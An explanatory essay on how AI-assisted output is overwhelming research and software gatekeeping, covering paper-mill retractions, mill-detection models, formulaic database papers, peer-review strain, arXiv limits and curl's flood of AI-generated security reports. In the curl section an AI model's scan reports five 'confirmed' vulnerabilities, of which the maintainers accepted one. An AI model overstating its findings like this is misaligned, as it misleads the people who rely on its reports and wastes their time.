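In April 2022 a chief editor raised concerns about one special issue. Hindawi's staff then found duplicated text in reviews, a few people who had done a great many reviews, and extremely fast replies from reviewers. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) reported the first result that September, 511 retractions across 16 journals. In October Hindawi stopped publishing special issues for three months and began investigating thousands of papers it had already published.

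At least two people assessed each paper for signs such as incoherent text, irrelevant citations or a compromised review. Software combined their answers into a score, and Hindawi retracted every paper that scored above a threshold. Hindawi said the publishing process had been undermined and it could no longer vouch for the papers. These retractions don't prove that the authors invented their results.

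Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023, more than all publishers combined had retracted in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Heathers later put the count at about 11,300, with retractions continuing. Hindawi's owner, Wiley, expected to lose $35–40 million in revenue in one financial year. Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023) reports that Web of Science, a major index of journals, dropped 19 Hindawi titles and that Wiley gave up the Hindawi brand.

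### How fast suspected fakes are multiplying

Richardson and colleagues wanted to see whether Hindawi was part of a wider problem. They gathered 32,786 suspected mill papers from lists compiled by experts, who had mostly looked for text, images or other features that unrelated papers shouldn't share. They then compared the growth in these papers with growth in the whole literature, in retracted papers, and in papers that had received comments on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss problems in published work.

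| | Time to double | Growth over six years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 15.0 years | × 1.3 |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | × 3.2 |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | × 3.5 |
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | × 16 |

The 1.5-year doubling time is for *suspected* papers, and the mills' actual output may have grown at a different rate. The lists contain only papers that somebody caught, so they would lengthen if more people looked or had better tools, even if the mills' output stayed the same. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale fraud may always have existed undetected. They also projected the trends forward from 2020, so the doubling times provide little evidence about the effect of chatbots.

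The gap between suspicion and retraction is easier to trust. Journals had retracted only 28.7% of the suspected papers that Richardson and colleagues could find in a large open index. Even among the papers with duplicated images, which can't all have reported real experiments as described, they had retracted about a third.

### Tortured phrases and what replaced them

Journals' plagiarism software compares a manuscript with published text. To get around it, mills ran copied passages through programs that replaced words with synonyms, often absurdly. "Breast cancer" became "bosom peril," and "support vector machines," a standard method in machine learning, became "assist vector machines." In July 2021 Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov released a tool that searches papers for these "tortured phrases."

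Language models can reword a passage without such blunders, so a mill that uses one no longer leaves this evidence. They can also write a paper from nothing. DSHR's Blog's *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) recounts how Raphael Wimmer, a computing researcher, used an OpenAI tool to write up an experiment he had never done, which took 54 seconds. The same post quotes Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of the preprint site arXiv, who says that readers often can't identify low-quality AI papers from the abstract, or even by skimming the full text.

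Some detectors look for subtler patterns. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (*BMJ*, 2026), Scancar, Byrne and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as mill products and 2,202 presumed genuine ones. It flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, or 9.87%. The share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. It passed 10% even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite them.

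In two tests the model caught 87% of the mill papers. It wrongly flagged 4% of the presumed genuine papers in one test and 1% in the other. When most papers are genuine, even a 4% error rate produces many false flags. If 100 of every 1,000 cancer papers came from mills, the model would catch 87 of them and wrongly flag 36 genuine papers, so about 30% of its flags would be wrong. If only 30 in 1,000 came from mills, an earlier estimate for biology and medicine as a whole, it would catch 26 and wrongly flag 39.

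The error rate in ordinary use could be higher still, because the presumed genuine papers came from four elite journals, three Nordic countries and Taiwan. A genuine but formulaic paper from an ordinary hospital may look more like a mill's work than any of those did. Scancar and colleagues think it unlikely that the model was simply picking out Chinese authors' English, because 90% of the mill papers it missed had first authors in China, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests.

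Flags peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. This may be because publishers had begun to keep mills out, because mills had switched to AI and new templates, or because the database did not yet list all the recent papers. The study can't show which. Its model was trained on papers that journals had already retracted, and retraction can take years, so it is probably best at recognising old templates.

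Three journals now use the model to help screen submissions. Editors make the final decision, and they don't tell authors when a paper is flagged, so that mills can't use that information to improve their templates.

### Formulaic papers from real data

A mill can avoid many of these detectors by using real data. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects data from thousands of Americans through interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and anyone can download the results. Free software packages extract the data and run standard analyses. An author can pick one factor, such as vitamin D, and one illness, such as depression, and report whether they are associated.

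In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers of this kind. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to October 9. The rise began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so chatbots can't be the whole cause. Suchak and colleagues don't attribute any particular paper to a mill, but they argue that the format suits mills.

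The number of papers using other databases has risen similarly. A *Nature* news story, reprinted by the Indonesian health site Mutu Pelayanan Kesehatan, reports that the number of papers using a group of large health databases rose from around 4,000 in 2021 to 11,500 in 2024, about 5,000 more than expected from earlier trends.

Each paper may analyse its data correctly and still add to a misleading literature. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if one at least as strong would appear less than 5% of the time when no real link exists. Someone who tests 20 unrelated factors therefore has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" link.

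If authors test 1,000 possible links, of which 50 are real, and each test detects a real link 80% of the time, they will find 40 real links and about 48 false ones. If they publish only the significant results, more than half of their papers will be wrong, and a reviewer who sees one of those papers can't tell how many other tests found nothing. A recent round of NHANES had more than 700 variables, which makes almost 245,000 pairs to test.

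Suchak and colleagues examined 28 papers that each linked a single factor to depression. They applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when more tests are run. Only 13 of the 28 links stayed significant, and the link to vitamin D was among those that didn't. A link that lost significance could still be real. The correction may also have been too lenient, because it counted only published tests.

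Authors can also choose which years to include. Of 14 papers about one marker of inflammation, ten used only part of the available data. Two of those ten tested the marker's link with diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other used data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had figures from 1999 to 2020. There may have been good reasons for some of these choices, but the more periods authors try, the more likely they are to find a result by chance.

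Frontiers, whose journals had published 22% of the 341 papers, now refuses many such submissions. It rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in a year because they were simple queries of public data, according to SUN MEDIA, a Taiwanese outlet that summarised a MedPage Today report in September 2026. More than 3,000 of them used NHANES. Authors who rely only on public data must now add a new experiment or data from their own institution.

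This rule spares editors from having to judge whether a paper is fake. It also restores effort as a sign of genuine research, because running a new experiment takes more work than downloading data. But it shuts out honest researchers who have a good question and no laboratory, and a dishonest author can still invent the experiment or try another publisher.

Suchak and colleagues would rather have data owners control access, and they point to UK Biobank, a British health database that researchers must apply to use. But UK Biobank is one of the databases in the *Nature* story, so requiring an application doesn't seem to be enough to prevent a surge.

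### Who found the fakes, and what stopped them

Outsiders pointed out problems at Hindawi long before its mass retractions. Heathers cites a paper from May 2020. In August 2021, a PubPeer commenter reported tortured phrases in it. Hindawi began its investigation in April 2022 and made most of its retractions in 2023. It therefore took about three years to catch the crude fakes of 2020, and Heathers was still finding nonsense in its archive later.

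By August 2022 critics had left more than 2,000 comments on Hindawi papers. Hindawi and Wiley had both said they did not actively monitor PubPeer, though they did investigate concerns people brought to them directly. In its white paper, Hindawi credits its own staff with spotting suspicious patterns but also thanks independent investigators, some of whom work under pseudonyms.

Volunteers could show that a paper was nonsense by reading it, and they could also compare dates and notice odd email addresses. But only the publisher could expose the ring behind the papers, because only the publisher could see the reviews and discover that the same few people were writing them across many journals.

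Hindawi closed the mills' main route into its journals by pausing special issues, and it sent letters to several hundred guest editors barring them from editing or publishing there again. Hindawi's Richard Bennett admitted to Retraction Watch that closing a ring at one publisher can move it to another. Other publishers also had mass retractions. Retraction Watch's *A new journal record* reports that one Sage journal passed 1,500 retractions.

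Some universities give credit only for papers in indexed journals, so an index can make a journal less attractive to a mill's customers by dropping it. Richardson and colleagues followed a business called ARDA that guaranteed publication in a list of journals. One journal on the list, about HIV/AIDS care, had published a paper on roasting hazelnuts. The index Scopus later dropped a third of the ARDA journals it covered in 2020, compared with 0.5% of journals overall. ARDA replaced the journals it lost, and its list grew from 14 journals in 2018 to 86 in 2024.

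Particular schemes ended, but there is no sign that the trade as a whole shrank. Publishers' best evidence against the rings came from how reviewers and editors behaved, and that evidence remains even if AI improves the papers' prose. It will be less useful against a researcher who uses AI to write a formulaic paper alone, since that person can submit it to an honest editor without the help of a ring.

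## Peer review: can reviewers keep up with submissions?

An honest editor who receives a formulaic paper still has to decide whether it deserves anyone's time. At *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, a managing editor first checks for plagiarism and other obvious problems. A deputy editor then decides whether to pass the paper to a senior editor who knows the subject better. The senior editor either rejects it or sends it to reviewers, whose reports inform the final decision.

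Culley (2018) gives a figure of 68.5 million hours a year spent reviewing for three million published articles, or about 23 hours per article. Editors spend additional hours, many of them on papers that never reach a reviewer or on inviting reviewers who turn out to be too busy.

### How fast submissions are growing

For much of the twentieth century, the number of published papers grew by 4–6% a year. Submissions are now growing several times as fast. Achim cites company reports for the growth at Elsevier and Springer Nature, two of the largest academic publishers. Josh Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, a system journals use to manage submissions, gives its growth figure in a blog post. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports the growth at arXiv.

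| | Period | Growth in submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 2024 to 2025 | About 20%, from 3.5 million to more than 4.2 million |
| Springer Nature | 2024 to 2025 | More than 30%, to 3.1 million |
| Journals on ScholarOne | First quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | 33% |
| arXiv | January–August 2025 to January–August 2026 | 27%, from 181,595 to 230,322 |

ScholarOne's growth had been 17% a year earlier, so submissions are rising faster. Some of the journals' growth may come from authors resubmitting the same papers more often, since a rejected paper usually goes to another journal and is counted again. If the average paper went to two and a half journals instead of two, submissions would rise 25% without anyone writing more papers.

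Dahl found that submissions grew fastest at the smallest journals. They rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Part of that gap is probably a statistical artefact, because a journal with an unusually quiet 2025 would fall into the smallest group and then seem to grow when it returned to normal. Still, small journals often depend on part-time editors and volunteers, so they would have the most trouble handling a real surge.

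The number of papers can grow without the number of bad papers growing. Nee and colleagues studied mathematics, where arXiv listings rose 33.5%. They compared mathematics with a weighted mix of other subjects that had tracked it closely since 2018, and found 11.9% more mathematics papers in early 2026 than the mix predicted. The same method was off by 1% to 7% when they tested it on earlier years. If the extra papers came mainly from people using chatbots to improve their prose, the jump should have come sooner. The timing fits better with AI becoming good enough to help with the mathematics itself, but paper counts can't establish that, or whether the results are worth having.

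### Are reviewers running out?

NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) summarises figures from Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne. Researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024.

Editors sent more than twice as many invitations in 2024 as in 2018, so the number of reviews that people agreed to write seems to have stayed about level. At each year's acceptance rate, 100 invitations in 2018 would have brought 43 acceptances, and 200 in 2024 would have brought 44. Achim similarly warns that the share of invitations accepted is a poor measure of capacity unless we also know how many people are available. ScholarOne's pool of reviewers grew 54% over roughly the same period, so the average person in it agreed to about a third fewer reviews.

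This decline began long before chatbots. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which the share of invitations that led to a finished review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

Reviewers have kept up with submissions as far as they have, without writing more reviews, partly because editors send them a smaller share of papers. Dahl reports that total decisions on submissions rose 43% between 2022 and 2025, while desk rejections rose 72%. The number of desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49. These figures imply that acceptances rose by only about 17%, so most of the additional submissions were rejected, many of them before any reviewer saw them.

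As a result, editors are spending more of their time looking for reviewers. According to American Nurse's *The Writing Mind*, it now takes an average of 4.5 invitations to get a reviewer, up from 2.3 in 2018. Silverchair reports that for every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer, or about five days each. At those rates, a paper that needs two reviews takes about nine invitations, and an editor who sent them one at a time would lose about five weeks to the seven that fail. Horizons' *Problems with peer review* (2026) describes a survey by researchers at Charles Sturt University in Australia, in which some editors had sent 30 requests to get two reviews.

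NISO quotes Silverchair as concluding that peer review is working "unevenly, inefficiently, under accumulating strain, but working." That may be true of the number of reviews, but the figures don't show whether each review still catches as many errors, which matters more to anyone who relies on the papers.

### What changed at one journal

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), written by editors of *Organization Science*, is the fullest account of how AI has affected a single journal. It examines 10,389 reviews and all 6,957 new submissions to the journal between January 2021 and February 2026, including the rejected papers that studies of published work leave out.

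Submissions reportedly rose 42% after ChatGPT's release. That figure comes from comparing January 2022–November 2023 with January 2024–November 2025, so the "before" period includes a year in which authors already had ChatGPT. If AI was already adding papers in 2023, the true effect is larger. But submissions were already climbing before chatbots, and some of the rise would probably have happened anyway.

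To identify AI writing, Gartenberg and colleagues ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores text from 0% (human) to 100% (AI). They also checked the full text of 230 papers. Abstracts with high scores usually belonged to papers with AI prose throughout, but some papers with low-scoring abstracts also had a good deal of AI text in the body, so the abstract scores probably underestimate AI use.

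The number of papers with little or no sign of AI fell after ChatGPT's release, and the whole increase in papers came from those with more AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI drove the growth. But many of the people who used AI might have written the same papers without it a few years earlier, in which case AI changed how they wrote without adding to the total.

Better evidence that AI added papers comes from business schools that care a lot about publication counts. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by their publications in 24 prestigious journals. Gartenberg and colleagues identified schools that then published more in those journals, and matched 48 of them with 48 that had similar records before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions rose more from the first group, and nearly all of the difference was in papers with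 signs of AI. Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a school's response to the ranking is a rough measure of what it rewards.

The papers also became harder to read. Flesch reading ease scores had been fairly steady from 2013 until late 2022, but by January 2026 the average was 1.28 standard deviations lower than in January 2021. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average abstract is now harder to read than about 90% of those from five years earlier. AI-heavy abstracts were worse on most measures of style, including word length and jargon, but they had less passive voice, less hedging and more specific details.

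Editors turned down far more of the papers with high scores:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions after ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Newport's figures on heavy AI use came from this journal, but the 3.2% and 12% he reports as acceptances are invitations to revise, and a revised paper can still be rejected. Gartenberg and colleagues also put the gap in desk rejections above and below a score of 30% at nearly 30 percentage points, but their own counts give 62% and 43%, a gap of 19 points.

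The editors probably didn't know which papers these were, but they rejected them more often even among equally readable papers, so they seem to have noticed something wrong besides the prose. That is evidence against the second view, at least for the kind of paper that authors were submitting in these years. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, similarly told Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI makes articles sound better while "the underlying argument isn't quite there." But an editor's impressions can't include weak papers that she mistook for good ones.

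Papers with more AI writing did significantly worse overall, but the difference was no longer significant when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author. Perhaps AI didn't make the papers worse, and people who rely heavily on it would have written weaker papers anyway.

The study also judges papers by what editors and reviewers decided, so a paper with invented data that fooled everyone would appear in the table as a success. Nearly all the articles the journal went on to publish had low AI scores, but a low score is weak evidence of how someone did the research. Gartenberg and colleagues' own article scored 8.8%, though they had used AI to outline it, find phrasing and write the code for its charts before revising the text heavily by hand.

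### How long extra editors can help

*Organization Science* coped with the surge by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, which kept each person's load level or reduced it. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 papers a year, about one every working day. More than 30% of the journal's reviews now show some AI writing, and those reviews tend to say less about a paper's data, so counting reviewers may understate the strain on them.

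Capacity at this journal was therefore not fixed, contrary to what the first view usually assumes. But a prestigious journal can find volunteers more easily than a small one, and doubling the staff works only for so long. If the workload grows by a share g every year and capacity then stays put, Naito shows that doubling capacity postpones saturation by

*ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)* years.

At 30% growth that is 2.6 years. *Organization Science* has been growing by about 19% a year, so its recruits might give it about four years. Slowing growth helps more. A journal that cut its growth from 30% to 15% would nearly double the time it had left. Submissions can't grow at these rates forever, and if they level off soon, one round of recruiting may be enough. Naito offers the model as a hypothesis and has not fitted it to any real institution.

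### Papers that cite work nobody wrote

Reviewers can miss problems that a quick search would find, even when they have time for a paper. Naito cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. These papers had all passed peer review, as had the ones ACL caught in its final checks.

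The word "probably" is needed because software can fail to find a real paper if its title is misspelled in the citation or no database lists it. If a program wrongly flags one genuine reference in 1,000, a paper with 50 genuine references has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm, about the same as the reported rate. Its chance of two or more is only 0.12%. Counting only papers with at least two suspect references therefore makes the estimate much more believable, as long as the mistakes are independent. But an author who cites many obscure reports could set off several false alarms at once.

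How much an invented reference matters depends on what the author used it for. In a list of background reading it may affect nothing else, but if it is the only support for a drug dose or a step in a proof, that claim has no basis until someone finds another source. An invented reference doesn't prove dishonesty. Dahl points out that an author who drafts with AI can submit a false citation without meaning to, and that the statements journals ask authors to sign don't deal with this well.

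Still, an author who was careless about references may have been careless about the experiments too. This clue may disappear once journals routinely screen references, because authors can run the same software before they submit and replace the references that fail, without correcting any other mistakes in the paper.

### What arXiv has tried

arXiv doesn't conduct peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each paper is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards, and then it goes online. With so little standing between an author and publication, arXiv felt the surge early, and it has brought in four restrictions in about a year.

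- In late 2025 its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers (which argue for a view) unless they had already passed peer review. This delays people who want to join a debate quickly.
- In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. An academic email address used to be enough. Newcomers who don't know anyone in the field lose most from this.
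- In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they haven't checked. CERN Courier (2026) explains that moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as an invented reference or a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) liked the idea but doubted that anyone could police it at scale.
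- On October 1 it limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three active at a time.

The first three restrictions didn't stop the growth. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Without the restrictions, the number might have been higher.

The cap hasn't reduced total submissions yet either. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,152 submissions in October, a record and 4% more than in September. Doubling in two years is an average of 3% growth a month, so October's rise shows no sign of a slowdown, though one month is very little evidence.

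The cap is likely to have only a small effect on the total. It allows two papers a month, or 16 in eight months, and Nee and colleagues found that only 0.49% of mathematics authors were named on ten or more papers between January and August 2026. That share had more than doubled from 0.21% a year earlier, but most of the growth in the total must have come from people the cap would rarely affect.

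The cap may still help the moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up far more than their share of moderators' time, which can delay everyone else's papers by days or weeks. If he is right, stopping those authors could save many hours while barely changing the number of submissions. Delays and requests for help from staff and moderators would then be better tests of the cap than the number of submissions. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 such requests, about one for every four or five papers.

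The limit applies to whoever uploads the paper, and telescoper (2026) expects big collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors do the uploading. Someone who works alone can't do that. Avasthi (2026) objects to counting rejected papers towards the limit, and to setting the pace of science by how many hours volunteers can spare. She argues that a researcher with good AI tools may get from one question to the next in days, so moderation should change instead. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures.

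The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, chose a limit that is harder to avoid. In 2025 it announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. Joint projects count towards the total of everyone who leads them, so a team can't get around the limit by taking turns to apply. The limit burdens researchers who lead several collaborations, including those who never used AI to write an application.

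### Who loses when editors filter harder

Submission fees would burden authors without grants or wealthy employers. Desk rejection is free for authors, but it leaves them without reviewers' reports to learn from. It may also affect some groups more than others. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely in countries where English isn't the main language had a desk rejection rate 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after Gartenberg and colleagues allowed for readability and AI use. Their topics or methods may have suited the journal less, or editors may have been harder on them. Many such authors use AI writing in the hope of being judged more fairly, but it didn't narrow the gap.

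Gartenberg and colleagues also searched for papers that *Organization Science* had rejected. They found 1.9% of the most AI-heavy ones in other journals, compared with 0.8% of those with little or no AI. The 1.9% is about eight papers, none of them in a selective journal, so it is only weak evidence that AI-heavy papers rejected by one journal get published in another.

AI-text detectors would save editors the most time, because software could reject papers before anyone opened them. The maker of Pangram, one such detector, says it correctly classifies 99.84% of human writing. If people had written all 4.2 million papers that Elsevier received in 2025, a detector that accurate would wrongly flag about 6,700 of them. An independent test cited by Gartenberg and colleagues found that Pangram raised fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 texts and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of samples written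 by four AI models from 2024 and 2025. These low error rates come from text that was wholly human or wholly AI, but many papers are now a mixture.

Even a perfect detector would reject some good papers. If *Organization Science* had automatically rejected every paper that scored above 30%, its reviewers would have been spared 454 papers, or 18% of those they received after ChatGPT's release, but the journal would have lost 55 papers that its editors thought worth revising. Gartenberg and colleagues found that newcomers to the field and teams from countries where English isn't the main language were the most likely to write with AI, so many of the 55 probably came from these groups.

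## Code review: do better AI contributions end the overload?

Software projects can screen submissions in a way that journals can't, because a computer can run the submitted code. When an engineer opens a pull request, most large projects automatically build the program with the change and run their tests. A test gives the program some input and compares the result with the right answer. If a change makes a payroll program pay someone twice, a good test fails within minutes, and the engineer has to fix the change before anyone else spends time on it.

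But tests cover only the mistakes that someone anticipated. A reviewer also has to judge whether the change belongs in the project, whether it opens a security hole and whether other engineers will understand it in a year. That requires reading the code, and there is a limit to how fast people can do it. In 2006 SmartBear, a company that sells review software, published a study of 2,500 reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when a change was longer than about 400 lines, and when they read more than about 500 lines an hour. The study couldn't count the defects they missed, so the longer changes may have had fewer defects per line to begin with.

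### curl's false reports, and then its true ones

curl, the free program for transferring data, runs in phones, cars, televisions and most online services. Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. He founded the project almost 30 years ago and still works on it full-time.

At curl, the overload came from security reports, in which someone claims to have found a flaw that an attacker could exploit. One of the project's maintainers then has to read the code and work out whether the flaw exists. Pull requests have not been a problem, because nobody needs to look at one until it has passed about 200 automated jobs.

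False reports take longer to dismiss when they are well written. In December 2023 someone sent curl a report of a memory error, written in good English with a proposed fix. Stenberg spent 19 minutes reading the code three times without finding the error. He then questioned the sender, whose replies were full of invented details, and closed the report that afternoon.

From 2019, curl rewarded people who reported real vulnerabilities, paying out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed ones. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. Stenberg ended the rewards on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive to send made-up flaws. He decided against charging a fee to submit reports because international payments would be a burden to handle and the fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

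Stenberg suspects the rewards attracted many of the false reports. But rewards can't be the whole explanation, because HackerOne, the company that hosted the scheme, told him that other open-source projects with rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no such surge.

Reports to curl dropped off at first, but from March they came faster than ever, even though curl no longer paid for them. Most were now good. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the rate at about double that of 2025, with 15–16% of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities. Many of the others described ordinary bugs. By May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

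The curl project had dropped its rewards just as AI tools were getting better at finding flaws. The better tools probably mattered more than the end of rewards. Stenberg thinks nearly every report now involves AI, and when he informally asked other projects, people from more than two dozen, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend.

### Why good reports made more work

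Suppose a team needs two hours to assess a report and ten hours to fix a real flaw and write the public notice about it. These times are invented, but the changes in volume and quality are close to curl's.

| | Reports | Real flaws | Other reports | Hours assessing | Hours repairing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 5 | 95 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Twice the reports, same quality | 200 | 10 | 190 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
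| Twice the reports, three times the share of real flaws | 200 | 30 | 170 | 400 | 300 | 700 |

If the number of reports doubles and the share that are valid triples, the team spends twice as long assessing reports and six times as long on repairs. The better reports take 200 hours more than the same number of poorer ones would have. Even if assessment took no time, the repairs alone would take longer than all of the team's work did before.

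The team now spends about 23 hours for each flaw it repairs, though, down from 50. At curl, better AI output increased the total workload but made the work more useful. That does little to help maintainers who were already working 50-hour weeks. In May, Stenberg wrote that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his hours.

A good report can save curl's maintainers some time. Stenberg asks people to include a proposed fix and a reproducer, a script that triggers the flaw. A reproducer can take a long time to make and very little time to check, but maintainers still have to decide whether the behaviour it demonstrates matters. In May, a scan of curl by Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team accepted one, as a minor flaw. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug.

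### Trying to keep up

In October 2026 curl fixed 22 vulnerabilities in a single release, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. The project had taken 24 years, until 2022, to record its first 111 vulnerabilities. The total was 188 by May 2026 and reached 237 with the October release, an increase of 49 in about five months.

The maintainers had stopped accepting security reports for the whole of July, and they used the time for holidays and neglected pull requests. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He couldn't yet tell whether attackers had taken advantage of it, but said he would be surprised if they had.

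In his weekly email of August 14, 2026, Stenberg wrote that the rate of reports was still rather low. On September 5, he mentioned an "extensive queue", most of it from Aisle, a company that scans code with AI. A single sender with a good tool can therefore take up much of a small team's time.

On October 26 curl began asking people to report minor vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that anyone can now follow the discussion and argue about how serious a flaw is. He expects each report to take as much work as before, but hopes that more people will share it. But attackers can also read about a flaw before the fix is released. If curl releases a new version every eight weeks and includes each fix in the next one, the average wait for a fix is four weeks.

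Reports of serious flaws still go through a private channel. In September Luna Tong of Anthropic found one of the worst flaws in years with the company's new code scanner. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Stenberg thinks an attempted attack would be much more likely to cause a crash. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A long queue of minor reports is dangerous partly because it might contain a report of a flaw this serious.

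Many of the newer reports are correct but nearly useless. Stenberg describes AI models trying strange combinations of curl's options, which no real application would use, until something unexpected happens. These reports resemble the sound but uninteresting papers that editors expect from AI, and rejecting them also takes work. In one case the team fixed a bug but declined to list it as a vulnerability, because exploiting it required very unlikely conditions. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which asked curl for its reasons three times between February and June before agreeing with the team.

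The flood may eventually subside, since the team has to fix each flaw only once. Stenberg mentions a suggestion that AI scanning will plateau, as fuzzing did. But new code brings new flaws, and better tools find old ones that earlier tools missed. After each release, researchers also use AI to look for similar mistakes and gaps in the fixes.

### How open-source projects limit pull requests

Many projects without curl's 200 automated jobs have been getting too many pull requests. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* attributes this to AI making contributions easier to create but not to review. GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, now lets projects limit pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off.

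*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI work. The number flagged rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Contributions may have improved since then, but maintainers may also have stopped flagging bad ones or found them harder to recognise. Some maintainers had flagged pull requests for a concrete reason, such as a change that broke the build, and others only because the code looked AI-generated.

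Poor work was only part of the growth in contributions. Mitchell (2026) reports in *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers* that the number of pull requests merged on GitHub nearly doubled in a year. Someone accepted those changes, though not necessarily after a careful review.

Few projects have responded by banning AI outright. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research finding that 78% of projects' AI policies allowed AI help, 51% required contributors to disclose it and 74% required a person to be involved. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 policies and found 188 measures against poor AI contributions. Almost half of these involved closing suspect pull requests quickly, about a fifth banning or blocking users, and 14% barring AI agents that work without human supervision.

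Rules about human involvement are hard to enforce. A maintainer can ask a contributor to explain a change, but the contributor can pass the question to a chatbot, as Stenberg suspected in 2023. Closing pull requests quickly saves time no matter who wrote them, but the project may lose a useful change from someone who explained it badly.

In June GitHub (2026) added a limit on how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open in a project at once. Unlike arXiv's monthly cap, this limit adjusts to the reviewers' pace. With a limit of two, a contributor can submit about two pull requests a week if maintainers take a week to decide on each, but only about two a month if they take a month. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that the cap also makes contributors choose their best work, which is the case Lawford makes for submission quotas. But the cap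 doesn't limit the number of contributors, so a project can still get too many pull requests if enough people send one each.

Other projects judge the contributor instead of the code. Ghostty has moved towards an invitation-only model, and a system called Vouch requires a trusted maintainer to vouch for each newcomer. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can hurt well-meaning first-time contributors most.

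An attacker can also earn trust. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers, in xz, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had made useful contributions to xz for about two years and become a maintainer before adding the backdoor, hiding part of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. As far as anyone knows, the attacker got past code review without using AI.

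### What happened to review at one company

The software company that He and colleagues studied couldn't review code as fast as its engineers produced it with AI, even though a company can choose who contributes and tell its engineers to review more. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's monthly output rose from 21 pull requests in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

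AI doesn't account for all of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had raised output by about 46%. Developers chose when to start using AI, so even that figure is uncertain. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in collections of code created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

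The number of people reviewing code grew by half while the number of pull requests tripled. Reviewers responded mostly by approving more changes without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved silently roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

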